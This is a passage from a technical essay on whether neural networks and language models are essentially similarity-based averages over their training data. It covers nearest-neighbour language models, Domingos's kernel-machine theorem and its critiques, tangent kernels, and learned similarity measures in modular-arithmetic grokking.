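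In one of their examples, the test text describes a touring rugby team that had "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". Several stored contexts also end in "impact on the" but are followed by other words, such as "district" or "game". The system gave almost all the weight to a passage from elsewhere in Wikipedia about the captain of the same team, and predicted "development" with a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.124 for the model alone.

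Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of the gain from adding an average over training contexts has little to do with retrieval. The neighbours' vectors come from a slightly earlier point in the network than the ones the model uses for prediction. When the researchers discarded the stored examples and trained a second output layer on those earlier vectors, they recovered about 55% of the improvement. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that ordinary models don't already average over their training contexts in their own feature space. If they did, adding the same average again should have changed little.

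They also found that an approximate search for neighbours worked better than an exact one, with a perplexity of 19.17 against 19.74. They suspect that the search errors keep the system from relying too closely on its stored text. If the benefit came from finding the most similar example, a more accurate search should have helped. The examples still contribute something, since performance kept improving as the researchers enlarged the store, and extra trained vectors could not close the gap.

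Xu and colleagues observe that the last layer of an ordinary language model also compares the context's vector with a set of learned vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the similarities into probabilities. Their model compared each context with 33,000 such vectors, and the store they added to it held about 150 million entries. Both the model and the added lookup thus predict by similarity in a learned space, but only the lookup compares the input with particular passages of training text.

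### What the lookup fails to add

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They added neighbours to three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, using either a general store of 610 million tokens or one made from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell on text that resembled the store. Accuracy often rose slightly on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, but it mostly stayed the same or fell on tasks that require several steps. On its own, Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 13.5% with the textbook store and 12.1% with the general store.

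The lookup does not seem to have helped reasoning. Geng and colleagues go further and conclude that the neighbours hurt it, but most of the drops are smaller than two percentage points and a few scores went up. When they searched for the best share to give the neighbours on two sets of questions, it was close to zero.

Adding the neighbours led to errors on some questions that the model alone answered correctly. One problem lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks for the number of instruments. The model alone correctly answered 11. The neighbours came from passages where a number came next, such as the completion time of a route, and the combined system answered 10. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco, but one neighbour was a context ending in "Supermarket giant" and followed by "Asda", and the combined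 system answered Asda.

In both cases the model got the right answer from practically the same vector that the search used, so the vector must have contained information that the search did not use. Distance gives all 4,096 coordinates the same importance, whereas the model's last layers have learned which of them matter for the next token. The same problem arose with the two stored points, where the choice of coordinates decided the answer. Plain distance can therefore be a poor measure of similarity even in a good learned feature space.

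In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made sure that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 24% to 46% on one set of factual questions and from 25% to 50% on another, whose questions combine two facts, but about half of the answers were still wrong. The researchers caution that larger models or larger stores of examples might behave differently.

There is even evidence against the idea that lookup is good for rare facts, which Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested based on examples like the rugby team. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) sorted the tokens to be predicted by how often they occur in the store. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 occurrences, the neighbours gave the correct token a lower probability than the model alone did, and the gap was widest for the rarest tokens. Usually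 the search had not found the rare token at all, because its few stored contexts are scattered among those of other tokens.

### Networks that imitate the lookup

In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced the store with a separate network, trained to take the context's vector and output the distribution that the neighbours would have produced. For five billion tokens of text, the network takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for the store. They built it from feed-forward layers because earlier research had described such layers as memories with keys and values, though the keys in these layers are learned numbers rather than stored passages.

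In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the same with a store of 207 billion tokens. They also tested how faithful such an imitation is in a smaller network trained on biology texts. On 1,024 contexts from its training data, the network's most probable token matched the neighbours' most probable token 87% of the time.

This weakens one of Shalizi's objections to his own first sketch. A model can behave much as if it were averaging over its training data without storing them, so the lack of storage does not refute the critic. The critic would have to show that ordinary training also produces a model that behaves this way.

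An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that ordinary training doesn't turn a network into an average over similar training contexts, or at least not to the same degree as training it explicitly to imitate one. They trained two networks of the same size on the same texts, one in the ordinary way and the other to imitate this average as well, and attached each in turn to the same model. On a biology test the model scored 5.4 alone, 13.0 with the ordinary network and 23.2 with the imitator. On a law test the imitator's lead was under two points. The imitator also reproduced more of its training text, exactly completing a hidden four-word phrase from the start of a training example in 57% of cases, compared with 23% for the ordinary network. If ordinary training already produced such an average, the explicit training should not have made so much difference.

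The imitators also help most on tasks where one would expect a memory to help. With a general memory attached, one model's score on trivia questions rose from 8.3% to 17.1%. Scores on a test of common sense rose by two to three points. Scores on a test of logical reasoning hardly moved, but this means little because the models scored between 21% and 23% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing.

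Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, found that a memory trained only to copy the neighbours can override answers the model already had right. They train theirs to correct the model's predictions instead, and it overrides 21% fewer correct answers than a memory trained on neighbours. Their memory also learns from the predictions the same model makes when it has a relevant passage in its prompt, instead of from the nearest-neighbour average.

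## Does training by gradient descent turn every network into a kernel machine?

The memory networks in the previous section needed special training to behave like an average over the training text. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) seems to show that ordinary training does something similar to every network. Domingos proves that the output of any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the training examples, whatever the number and design of the model's layers.

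Domingos concludes that deep networks are a kind of kernel machine, a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". He also thinks the result casts doubt on the common view that networks discover new representations of their data. In the slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he summarizes this as the claim that networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". The proof is correct and fits on a page, but whether his conclusions follow depends on the particular properties of that kernel.

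### From small steps to a sum over examples

Let f(x) be the network's answer to x under its current weights w₁ to w_d, and let eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be its current error on training example i. Training reduces half the sum of the squared errors. (The proof works for any differentiable measure of error, but this one keeps the formulas short.)

1. If the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path, which mathematicians call a gradient flow. Weight w_j then moves at the speed −[e₁·∂f(x₁)/∂w_j + … + eₙ·∂f(xₙ)/∂w_j].
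2. By the chain rule, the answer to any query x changes at a rate that we get by multiplying ∂f(x)/∂w_j by the speed of w_j and adding up the results for all weights.
3. Inserting the speeds and grouping the terms by training example gives the rate −[e₁K_t(x, x₁) + … + eₙK_t(x, xₙ)]. Here K_t(x, x′) is the inner product of two lists of derivatives, one for x and one for x′. This is the tangent kernel at time t.
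4. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end, at time T, gives the final answer: f_T(x) = f₀(x) − [∫e₁K_t(x, x₁)dt + … + ∫eₙK_t(x, xₙ)dt].
5. Domingos calls the accumulated similarity K(x, xᵢ) = ∫K_t(x, xᵢ)dt the path kernel. Multiplying and dividing each term by it gives

f_T(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

where b is f₀(x), the answer of the untrained network, and aᵢ = −∫eᵢK_t(x, xᵢ)dt / ∫K_t(x, xᵢ)dt. So aᵢ is an average of the error on example i, with its sign reversed, that gives more weight to the times when x and xᵢ were similar.

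The tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's answer to another. Suppose a network that scores film reviews takes a step that lowers its score for "the movie was bad". If the same step also lowers its score for "I would rather have watched paint dry", the tangent kernel of the two reviews is positive at that moment. The path kernel adds up this similarity over all of training.

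### Coefficients that depend on the query

The last formula has the form of a kernel machine, except that aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos himself notes. In an ordinary kernel machine, training fixes aᵢ and b, and the query affects the output only through the kernel.

The difference matters because a training example can contribute different amounts to a network's answers for two queries that are equally similar to it, which is impossible in an ordinary kernel machine. Suppose training lasts two hours, and the network's answer to one example is too low by 1 during the first hour and by 0.2 during the second. Query P has a tangent kernel of 1 with this example in the first hour and 0 in the second, while query Q has 0 and then 1. Both queries end up with a path kernel of 1, but the example adds 1 to the answer for P and only 0.2 to the answer for Q.

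Step 5 adds nothing to step 4. We can multiply and divide by any nonzero quantity, so once the coefficients may depend on the query, every function can be written as such a sum with almost any kernel. The theorem's content is in the formula of step 4, which describes how each example changed the answer during training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, recommend stopping there for a similar reason. They write that the network's rate of change at each moment, rather than the trained network, is exactly a kernel machine. Training is then a long series of kernel machines, each of which changes the kernel the next one uses.

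The offset b is harmless when training starts from random weights, because an untrained network's output contains no information about the task. But suppose a company trains a finished language model further on medical questions. If we apply the theorem to the further training alone, b is the original model's entire output, and the sum over medical examples explains only the change from that output.

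In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object mainly to the dependence on the query and show how to remove it for networks that classify inputs. They treat the logarithms of the class probabilities as the network's outputs. The usual error measure is minus the logarithm for the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1, however wrong the network is. The coefficients are therefore the same for every query and throughout training. The offset is also constant if the untrained network gives every input the same output, which they ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

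Their version also drops the assumption of infinitely small steps. Within each training step, they keep the derivatives for the training examples fixed and average those for the query over the step. On a set of handwritten digits, using 200 evaluations per step reproduced the network's predictions well, while using a single evaluation, which corresponds to Domingos's formula, did not.

The repair makes the result less useful to anyone who wants to deflate networks, because constant coefficients contain no information about how well the network has learned each example, and the kernel has to contain it instead. When a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the log probability with respect to that class's score is 0.5, so the network can still raise the log probability noticeably. At a probability of 0.99 the derivative is 0.01, and the example contributes hardly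 anything more. Bell and colleagues observe that the kernel represents nearly all the information the network uses. On their reading, a network mostly fits a transformation of the input space, after which only a trivial calculation remains. The network is then a kernel machine in the strict sense, but almost all of its learning consists of learning the kernel.

### A kernel that records what the network learned

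Nobody can write down the path kernel before training, because it depends on the path the weights take, and the training data determine that path. A network with only three weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = u·(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂)

Its derivatives are v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ for the weight u, ux₁ for v₁ and ux₂ for v₂. The tangent kernel is therefore

K_t(x, x′) = (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂)(v₁x₁′ + v₂x₂′) + u²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

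Suppose u starts at 1 and v₁ and v₂ start at 0. The kernel is then x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which treats both coordinates alike. We train the network on two examples, (1, 0) with the answer 1 and (0, 1) with the answer 0. Gradient flow ends at u = 1.27, v₁ = 0.79 and v₂ = 0, and the kernel becomes 2.24x₁x₁′ + 1.62x₂x₂′. Only the first coordinate affects the right answer, and training has made it count for more than the second in the similarity measure.

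Domingos argues against representation learning by saying that deep learning, like other methods, relies on predefined features. On his account, these features are the gradients of a predefined function, and gradient descent only selects among them. The function's formula is predefined, but its gradients depend on the weights. In the small network, the derivative with respect to u is 0 for every input at the start of training and 0.79x₁ at the end. The feature map therefore changes during training, which is what people mean by feature learning.

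Guo, He and Morel (2026) repeat the argument more carefully in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. They say that gradient descent selects features from a space that the network's architecture fixes. This is true, but the architecture also fixes the set of functions the network can compute, so by the same reasoning training could never give a network a new ability. Learning consists mostly of selecting the right features from an enormous space.

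Courtois and colleagues point out that the last layer of most networks is linear, so the derivatives with respect to its weights are the outputs of the layer before it. This weakens the argument further, because it means the tangent features include the network's internal representation of the input. If that representation contains the product of two numbers, as the feature map in the multiplication example did, the theorem can be true of a network that multiplies correctly.

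On the question of memorising, Domingos describes the weights as a superposition of the training examples, and step 1 supports this in a sense. The total movement of the weights is a sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by the error at the time. But the terms of a sum can't be recovered from the total alone, just as 12 could be 7 plus 5 or 8 plus 4. The theorem's formula describes how training led to an answer, while the trained network computes that answer by running the query through its final weights. Evaluating the formula instead requires all the training examples and the weights at every moment of training, and Bell and colleagues had to save and reload their network for every step.

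The terms of the sum also don't show what the network would have answered without a given training example. Leaving that example out would have changed the path of the weights during training, and so the similarity of every other example to the query.

Domingos also uses the theorem to explain why networks are brittle. He writes that their performance can fall quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example, as one would expect of kernel methods in high-dimensional spaces. That expectation holds for kernels that use a fixed measure of similarity, which decreases with the raw distance between inputs. But elsewhere in the same discussion, he praises the path kernel because its measure is learned and does not have to decrease in this way. The peaks of a sine wave, for example, are close together in gradient space even if they are arbitrarily far apart as inputs.

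The kernels that Bell and colleagues computed don't behave like kernels that fade with distance either. They trained a small network to sort points into three groups and found that the kernel values were not proportional to raw distance. In most directions, the kernel's estimates became more stable and more confident farther from the training data. This is a fault, since a good method should be less confident about unfamiliar inputs, but a different one from the fault Domingos's explanation predicts.

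### Very wide networks

The fixed-kernel claim is true for networks in the limit of infinite width. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the tangent kernel for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, two years before Domingos's paper. They proved that in this limit the kernel at the start of training depends only on the number of layers, the nonlinear function inside the units and the spread of the random starting weights, not on the particular weights drawn. They also proved that the kernel then stays constant throughout training.

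The three-weight network shows why. Suppose we add the outputs of m copies of it and divide the sum by √m, which is how Jacot and colleagues scale their layers. All copies start with the same weights as before and learn from the same two examples.

| Number of copies | Final v₁ in each copy | Kernel's weights on the two coordinates at the start | The same at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1 and 1 | 2.24 and 1.62 |
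| 100 | 0.10 | 1 and 1 | 1.020 and 1.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 1.0002 and 1.0001 |

All three networks learn the right answers. With 10,000 copies, each weight needs to move only slightly because so many move together, and the derivatives barely change between the start and end of training. Jacot and colleagues describe the same effect in real networks, where each unit changes less as the layers grow, but together the units still change enough for the network to learn. The scaling matters as well as the width, and they note that dividing by the square root greatly reduces the influence of the connection weights during training.

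A constant kernel also stops the coefficients from varying with the query. If K_t never changes, it cancels in the fraction that defines aᵢ, which becomes the plain average of the error over training, with its sign reversed. Apart from its random starting output, an infinitely wide network of this kind is a kernel machine in the ordinary sense, with a similarity measure fixed before training. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

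Even a fixed kernel can be a less crude measure of similarity than word overlap. Domingos rightly observes that the architecture builds knowledge into the kernel. For example, a network designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture has a kernel that already allows for shifts in position. So knowing that a network has a fixed kernel doesn't tell us how well that kernel measures similarity.

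### Why ordinary training leaves this regime

Real networks have a limited number of units, so their weights must move far enough to change the derivatives, as in the first row of the table, and the kernel changes with them. Guo and colleagues therefore hold that networks of finite width are not equivalent to machines with a fixed kernel, and they note that the best networks clearly outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts.

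In one of their experiments, a network was trained to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a slightly smaller disc. A point's 100 nearest neighbours by raw distance were a mixture of both classes, but its 100 nearest by the tangent kernel came increasingly from its own class as training went on. They found the same in networks that classify pictures. Before training, the tangent kernel's similarities showed no clear relation to the classes, but afterwards pictures of the same class were very similar by this measure and pictures of different classes were hardly similar at all.

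They also trained a network to reproduce a square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values. Inputs on either side of a jump were almost identical as numbers but far apart in the trained network's gradient space. When the target was a smooth sine wave, nearby inputs stayed similar. The same kind of network thus learned a different measure of similarity for the same inputs on each task. Consistent with this, *Mode Dynamics* (2026) reports that a reconstruction using the derivatives along the path of training matches a small network's behaviour better than one that keeps the derivatives of the untrained network.

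Some work on language models assumes a constant kernel. *LARK* (2026), which proposes a way to choose worked solutions for training reasoning models, derives one of its conditions by assuming that a pretrained language model stays in the lazy regime during fine-tuning, the further training on a narrower set of texts. The paper does not establish this assumption, but it may well be reasonable, since fine-tuning often changes a model only slightly. However, the kernel that stays constant is the one pretraining produced from an enormous amount of text, so the lazy regime would support the frozen version of the learned-similarity claim, not the fixed-kernel claim.

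Developers also train language models differently from the networks in Domingos's setting, using small random batches of examples and methods such as Adam. Adam takes past steps into account and adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Domingos expected his theorem to extend to such variants but did not prove it. Guo and colleagues have since proved it for Adam and three other common methods. Adam changes the similarity measure by giving less weight to directions in which the gradients have been large or erratic. The result is about the average output over many random runs, and it assumes smooth functions, which excludes some common types of unit. The remaining error vanishes as the steps become smaller, but for Adam it shrinks only as fast as the square root of the step size.

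In a second paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), Guo, He and Morel calculate part of the remaining error. For ordinary gradient descent, this part is another sum over training examples, with a kernel that also depends on the curvature of the error. Random batches add a further term, which depends on the noise in the batches and the curvature of the network's output at the query. This term is not a similarity between the query and a training example in the sense of the theorem. It is small when the steps are small, so Domingos's claim that the network is "approximately" a kernel machine still holds, although nobody has measured how good the approximation is for a large language model.

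### Does the theorem limit what a network can do with new cases?

Courtois and colleagues agree with Domingos that networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot be expected to handle very different inputs. They reason that the formula compares a new input with known ones, and that nothing in it suggests a more powerful way to generalize. They then test this on a task that a simple algorithm can solve.

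The network is given the outline of a shape and has to fill it in. According to Courtois and colleagues, a program can do this by scanning each row of pixels from left to right and switching between "outside" and "inside" at every outline pixel, and a deep enough network could carry out the same steps. They trained a U-Net, a common image-processing network, on 10,000 shapes. On new shapes of the same kind it scored 99.80%, where the score is the area shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the total area they cover. It even solved cases that might confuse a person. But on a much more complicated shape it scored only 51%. A network that had learned the switching rule would have had no difficulty with that shape.

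This is good evidence that the network had not learned the rule, but weaker evidence that the theorem explains why. The kernel for this task was too large to compute, so Courtois and colleagues did not show that the difficult shape was far from the training shapes by the learned measure. They also trained the U-Net with a more complex method than their version of the theorem covers.

In a one-dimensional version, the same team built a network whose layout matches the switching rule. When the network was at least four times as wide as necessary, training found the correct solution without help. Trained on rows with 10 outline pixels, it filled in rows with 20 almost perfectly, with an error of about one in ten million. But when they slightly enlarged the window that one layer looks at, the network no longer found the solution. When they added extra layers, it found only an approximate one,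 with an error that grew from 0.0001 on rows with 4 outline pixels to 0.01 on rows with 20.

Courtois and colleagues take the fragility as further support for Domingos and conclude that a network learns only by similarity, so there will never be a guarantee that it extrapolates. They are right that there is no guarantee, but they also write that a network trained by gradient descent is inherently unable to do more than interpolate. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which would apply as much to a trained network that carried out the switching rule exactly as to one that failed.

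Another of their experiments is more instructive, because they used plain gradient descent and could compute the kernel. Each input is a row of 64 positions, two of which contain a 1, and the network has to decide whether position 32 lies between them. After training on 1,024 examples, a small network classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly.

No kernel machine based on raw distance could have done this. Consider the inputs with ones at the following positions:

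- 10 and 20, where the right answer is no
- 40 and 50, where it is also no
- 10 and 40, where it is yes
- 20 and 50, where it is also yes

The raw distance between two inputs depends only on how many ones they share. Such a machine therefore scores any input outside the training set as a constant plus one number for each of the input's two positions. The two "no" inputs together contain the same four positions as the two "yes" inputs, so both pairs have the same total score. The "no" scores therefore cannot both be below the threshold while the "yes" scores are both above it.

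The same argument rules out the lazy regime. For inputs of this kind, the kernel that Jacot and colleagues derived also depends only on how many ones two inputs share. Their infinitely wide networks would therefore fail on unseen inputs, except where their random starting output happened to produce the right answer. The small network must have succeeded because its kernel changed during training. It is a kernel machine in Domingos's loose sense, and it follows the right rule on every possible input.

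Examining the kernel did not show how the network does this. When Courtois and colleagues plotted the tangent features, the inputs fell into three groups that fit the rule well: those with both ones to the left of the centre, those with both to the right, and those with one on each side. But the most similar inputs under the normalised kernel were those that shared a one, as with raw distance, and the team found it very hard to explain the network's decisions from the similarities alone. In their easier tasks, such as separating a small disc from a circle around it, the kernel's neighbours had given a clear picture. The kernel seems least helpful as an explanation where the network does something that raw distance cannot.

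Guo and colleagues continue this line of work with a "feature-space memory" view of learning, in which a network stores information about its training examples in gradient space and retrieves it by similarity. They too report failures on unfamiliar inputs. After training on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, the network's features separated these digits well, but the digits 5 to 9 did not form clear groups. We would expect this from a frozen measure of similarity.

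The test with printed digits in *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization* (Morel, Guo and He, 2026) is less clear. The paper describes the performance of a network trained on handwriting as poor, but its results for the individual digits add up to 77 correct answers out of 100, where guessing would give about 10. The network was more reliable at recognising the printed digits that were more similar to the handwritten ones in gradient space. So the learned measure gives some indication of where the network will fail, and in this case the network can handle a good deal that it never saw in training.

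Their simplest and most convincing example is a network with six units, trained on the line y = 2x + 1 using inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit switches on only when the input exceeds 2, so no training example activated it and training never adjusted it. For inputs above 2, its untrained weights affect the output. The problem is detectable from the gradients without checking any outputs, because inputs above 2 have nonzero derivatives for weights whose derivatives were zero for every training example. When the researchers moved the unit's threshold into the training range, the mismatch disappeared and the error on test inputs fell steadily.

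## What does learning the similarity measure add?

To find out what a kernel gains by changing during training, we can compare methods that use the same data, some with a fixed measure of similarity and some with a learned one. Learning the measure adds very little on some tasks, but on others the methods with a fixed measure fail on every new case and those with a learned one get them all right.

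### Why neighbours can be a bad guide

The Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2) from the two-point example is local, so the answer for a new input depends mainly on nearby examples. This works well if the right answer changes slowly as the input changes. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, showed how many examples a local kernel method needs when the answer changes often.

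For inputs along a line, a known theorem limits a weighted sum of k Gaussians of equal width to at most 2k sign changes. A Gaussian kernel machine therefore needs at least 500 training examples to reproduce 1,000 sign changes of a sine wave, although the rule "take the sine" describes the whole wave.

Parity is worse. The input is a row of d bits, and the task is to decide whether the number of ones is even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. Bengio and colleagues prove that a machine with Gaussians centred on possible inputs needs at least half of those inputs to solve the problem. For 30 bits, that is more than 500 million examples. With some training set sizes, a kernel machine can fit its examples perfectly and give the wrong answer on new inputs.

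If the Gaussians can sit anywhere, instead of only on possible inputs, 31 of them are enough to compute the parity of 30 bits. So the restricted version needs more largely because it has to compare each new input with actual examples by raw distance. The switching rule that the U-Net failed to learn for filling in shapes is also a parity rule, because a pixel is inside the shape if the number of outline pixels to its left is odd.

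The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. If a typical local method reaches a certain error with 100 examples in one dimension, it needs about 400,000 to reach the same error in ten. Only the dimension of the surface the data lie on matters, which supports Chollet's view that interpolation works on natural images because they fill a small, smooth region. But a low dimension doesn't help if the answer keeps changing along the surface.

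Bengio and colleagues argue that a method needs some assumption beyond "nearby inputs have similar answers" to learn such functions, not that the functions are unlearnable. Sine and parity each take one line of code, so a method that prefers short programs could learn them from few examples.

### Networks compared with their own fixed kernels

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how much neural networks gain from learning their features. They compared each network with a kernel machine that used the network's tangent kernel from before training. Both learned from the same data, and the kernel was derived from the network's architecture, but the kernel machine's similarity measure stayed fixed.

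One task was a "staircase" function of 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1. The function is the sum of eight products, such as z₇, z₂z₇ and z₀z₂z₇, which can be ordered so that each includes at least one new input. Beyond about 1,000 training examples, the network's error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernel machine's. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two performed about equally well up to about 10,000 examples. The fixed kernel of an image network already favours patterns among neighbouring pixels, which suits photographs, but the fixed kernel for the staircase task doesn't favour the right eight products.

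The same team also found that the amount of feature learning is a poor guide to its value. They measured how far the tangent kernel moved during training, once with the real labels and once with shuffled labels, from which a network can learn nothing that applies to new cases. On the photographs, this measure did not distinguish real labels from shuffled ones. On the staircase task, the kernel moved further with real labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the network's output removed this difference but hardly changed the error on new inputs.

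Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. In small transformers that learned arithmetic, the internal representations always concentrated into fewer directions before the models succeeded on new cases. The representations in plain feed-forward networks also concentrated, but those networks did not then succeed on new cases.

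These results show that the fact that a network has learned its own features is, by itself, weak evidence of competence. A network that memorises random labels also learns its own features. Learned features can still be useful, as the large gain on the staircase task shows.

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated exactly when feature learning from a single step of gradient descent helps a very simple network, one that is infinitely wide and has no nonlinear units. Each training example can be given a score by adding up all the stored answers, each weighted by the similarity between its own example and the one being scored. In the network's measure of similarity, the step makes two examples more similar if their scores have the same sign and less similar if the signs differ.

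This kind of feature learning can improve predictions if the inputs vary strongly in one direction and the right answer depends on that direction. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the right answer doesn't depend on the main direction, no amount of this learning will outperform a well-tuned kernel machine that uses the original kernel.

### Addition on a small clock

Modular addition has plenty of structure, but neighbouring examples don't help solve it. We add two numbers and, as on a clock, subtract the modulus if the sum equals or exceeds it. With modulus 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and 2 + 4 gives 6 − 5 = 1.

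Suppose a program has stored the answers for 24 of the 25 pairs, and the query is the remaining pair, (2, 4). Researchers usually give such programs the numbers in one-hot coding, where each number becomes five digits, with a 1 marking its position and 0s elsewhere. Here 2 becomes 00100 and 4 becomes 00001, so the query is 0010000001. In this code, any two different numbers are equally far apart. The program has no indication that 3 comes after 2 or that the digits stand for quantities.

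The stored pairs closest to the query share one number with it, such as (2, 3) or (0, 4). All eight of them have wrong answers, because changing only one of the two numbers always changes the sum. The pairs with the right answer, (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 2), share no number with the query and are as far away as possible. A kernel smoother with the kernel exp(−d²/2) distributes its weight as follows:

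| Answer | Stored pairs that share a number with (2, 4) | Stored pairs that share none | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0 | 4 | 11% |
| 0, 2, 3 or 4 (each) | 2 | 3 | 22% |

The right answer ranks last, as it would with any kernel that favours closer pairs. A kernel machine can use negative coefficients, but it still ranks the right answer last. Fitted to the same 24 pairs with the same kernel, it gives the right answer a score of −0.12 and each wrong answer a score of +0.26.

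*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a limit on kernel methods that treat the numbers as interchangeable names, as the one-hot code does. Unless such a method is trained on at least a certain fraction of all possible data, it does hardly better at modular addition than a program that always outputs zero. The theorem does not specify this fraction, but the example shows that even 24 out of 25 pairs can be too few.

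Now suppose the program uses a different feature map, which sends the pair (a, b) to the complex number exp(2πi(a+b)/5), a point (a+b)/5 of a full turn around a circle. The query (2, 4) lands at six fifths of a turn, the same point as one fifth. The stored pairs (0, 1), (1, 0), (3, 3) and (4, 2) also land there, and all the others land elsewhere. Nearest-neighbour lookup now correctly returns 1, and it would answer every query correctly with only one stored pair for each possible answer.

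As in the 13 × 12 example, this success is unsurprising, because the feature map has already added the numbers and lookup only supplies the name of the point. The example shows what a suitable measure can do, but not whether a program could find one from data.

### A kernel machine that learns its measure

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, show that a program can. They used the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that several of them had helped to develop earlier. It is an ordinary kernel machine with one addition, a table of numbers M that determines how much each input coordinate, and each pair of coordinates, counts in the comparison. At the start, M treats all coordinates alike. The machine then repeats these steps:

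1. It fits a kernel machine to the training examples, using the current M. The fit is exact, so the error on the training examples is zero.
2. At each training example, it calculates how strongly each output would react to a small change in each input coordinate. These sensitivities form a list for every output, called a gradient.
3. It multiplies every gradient by itself, entry by entry in all combinations, which gives a square table, and averages these tables over the training examples. The result is the average gradient outer product.
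4. It takes the matrix square root of this average as the new M and returns to step 1. This has the same effect as transforming all the inputs and then using the original kernel.

Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the fitted function is f(x) = x₁. Its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the average gradient outer product has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, distance depends only on the first coordinate. If the fitted function is x₁ + x₂ instead, the gradient is (1, 1) and all four entries are 1. Distance then depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so the distance between A at (1, 3) and B at (3, 1) from the two-point example is zero. The method can therefore learn to compare inputs by combinations of coordinates, as well as to ignore some coordinates.

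Mallinar and colleagues applied the machine to arithmetic with modulus 61 and trained it on a random part of the 3,721 possible pairs. After the first round, it fitted all its training pairs but got almost none of the others right. With one of the kernels they used, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for the first eight rounds, and the size of the errors stayed the same, even for the output that should have been highest. Accuracy then rose to 100% within a few more rounds. The same happened with subtraction, multiplication and division.

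The training pairs, the kernel's formula and the fitting procedure were the same in every round, and the coefficients changed only because M did. Training error was zero throughout, so it could not show whether the machine had learned to add or had only stored its examples. This is a clean comparison of a fixed and a learned measure, and the learned measure accounts for the entire difference in results.

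Researchers call such a late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". They first observed it in neural networks, and some explain it by gradient descent or the size of a network's weights. The Recursive Feature Machine relies on neither. It fits its coefficients by solving equations and uses gradients only to update M. Truong and colleagues accept that grokking therefore doesn't require a neural network.

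Although accuracy jumped, Mallinar and colleagues found that M had approached its final pattern almost steadily from the start. They could measure this only after the fact, because one of their measures requires knowing the final pattern and the other requires the finished machine.

### The pattern in the learned measure

For modulus 61, M has 122 rows and columns and consists of four blocks. Two blocks compare the first number of one pair with the first number of another, and the second with the second. After training, the entries in these blocks depend on little more than whether the two numbers are the same. The other two blocks compare the first number of one pair with the second number of the other. These blocks are circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end. Each entry therefore depends only on the difference between the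 two numbers modulo 61. In a picture of M, these blocks show diagonal stripes, one for each difference.

Stripes help with addition because comparing two pairs uses the same stripe twice if their sums match and two different stripes if they don't. Let c(k) be the strength of the stripe for difference k. When the machine compares (a, b) with a stored pair (a′, b′), these blocks contribute c(b′ − a) + c(b − a′), and the two differences are equal exactly when the pairs have the same sum. With modulus 5, comparing (2, 4) with (3, 3) gives differences of 1 and 1, while comparing it with (2, 3) gives 1 and 2.

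The quadratic kernel, one of the two that the team used, squares the result. Squaring makes the similarity higher on average when the same stripe is used twice, as long as the stripes have different strengths. If the strengths are random numbers between 0 and 1 and we ignore the other two blocks, pairs with the same sum have an average similarity of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for pairs with different sums. This small difference is unreliable for any single comparison, but the kernel machine combines many comparisons and can weight them as needed.

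The exact strengths should therefore hardly matter, and an experiment confirms this. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a randomly generated circulant pattern and trained a standard kernel machine on them, without updating M. The machine generalised, and did better than the machines that learned their own pattern.

The kernel with the random pattern was fixed before the machine received any data, and it still solved the task. But the random pattern was generated using prior knowledge of the kind of pattern the task needs. In this task, learning the measure adds the ability to find the pattern from examples alone, as the Recursive Feature Machine did.

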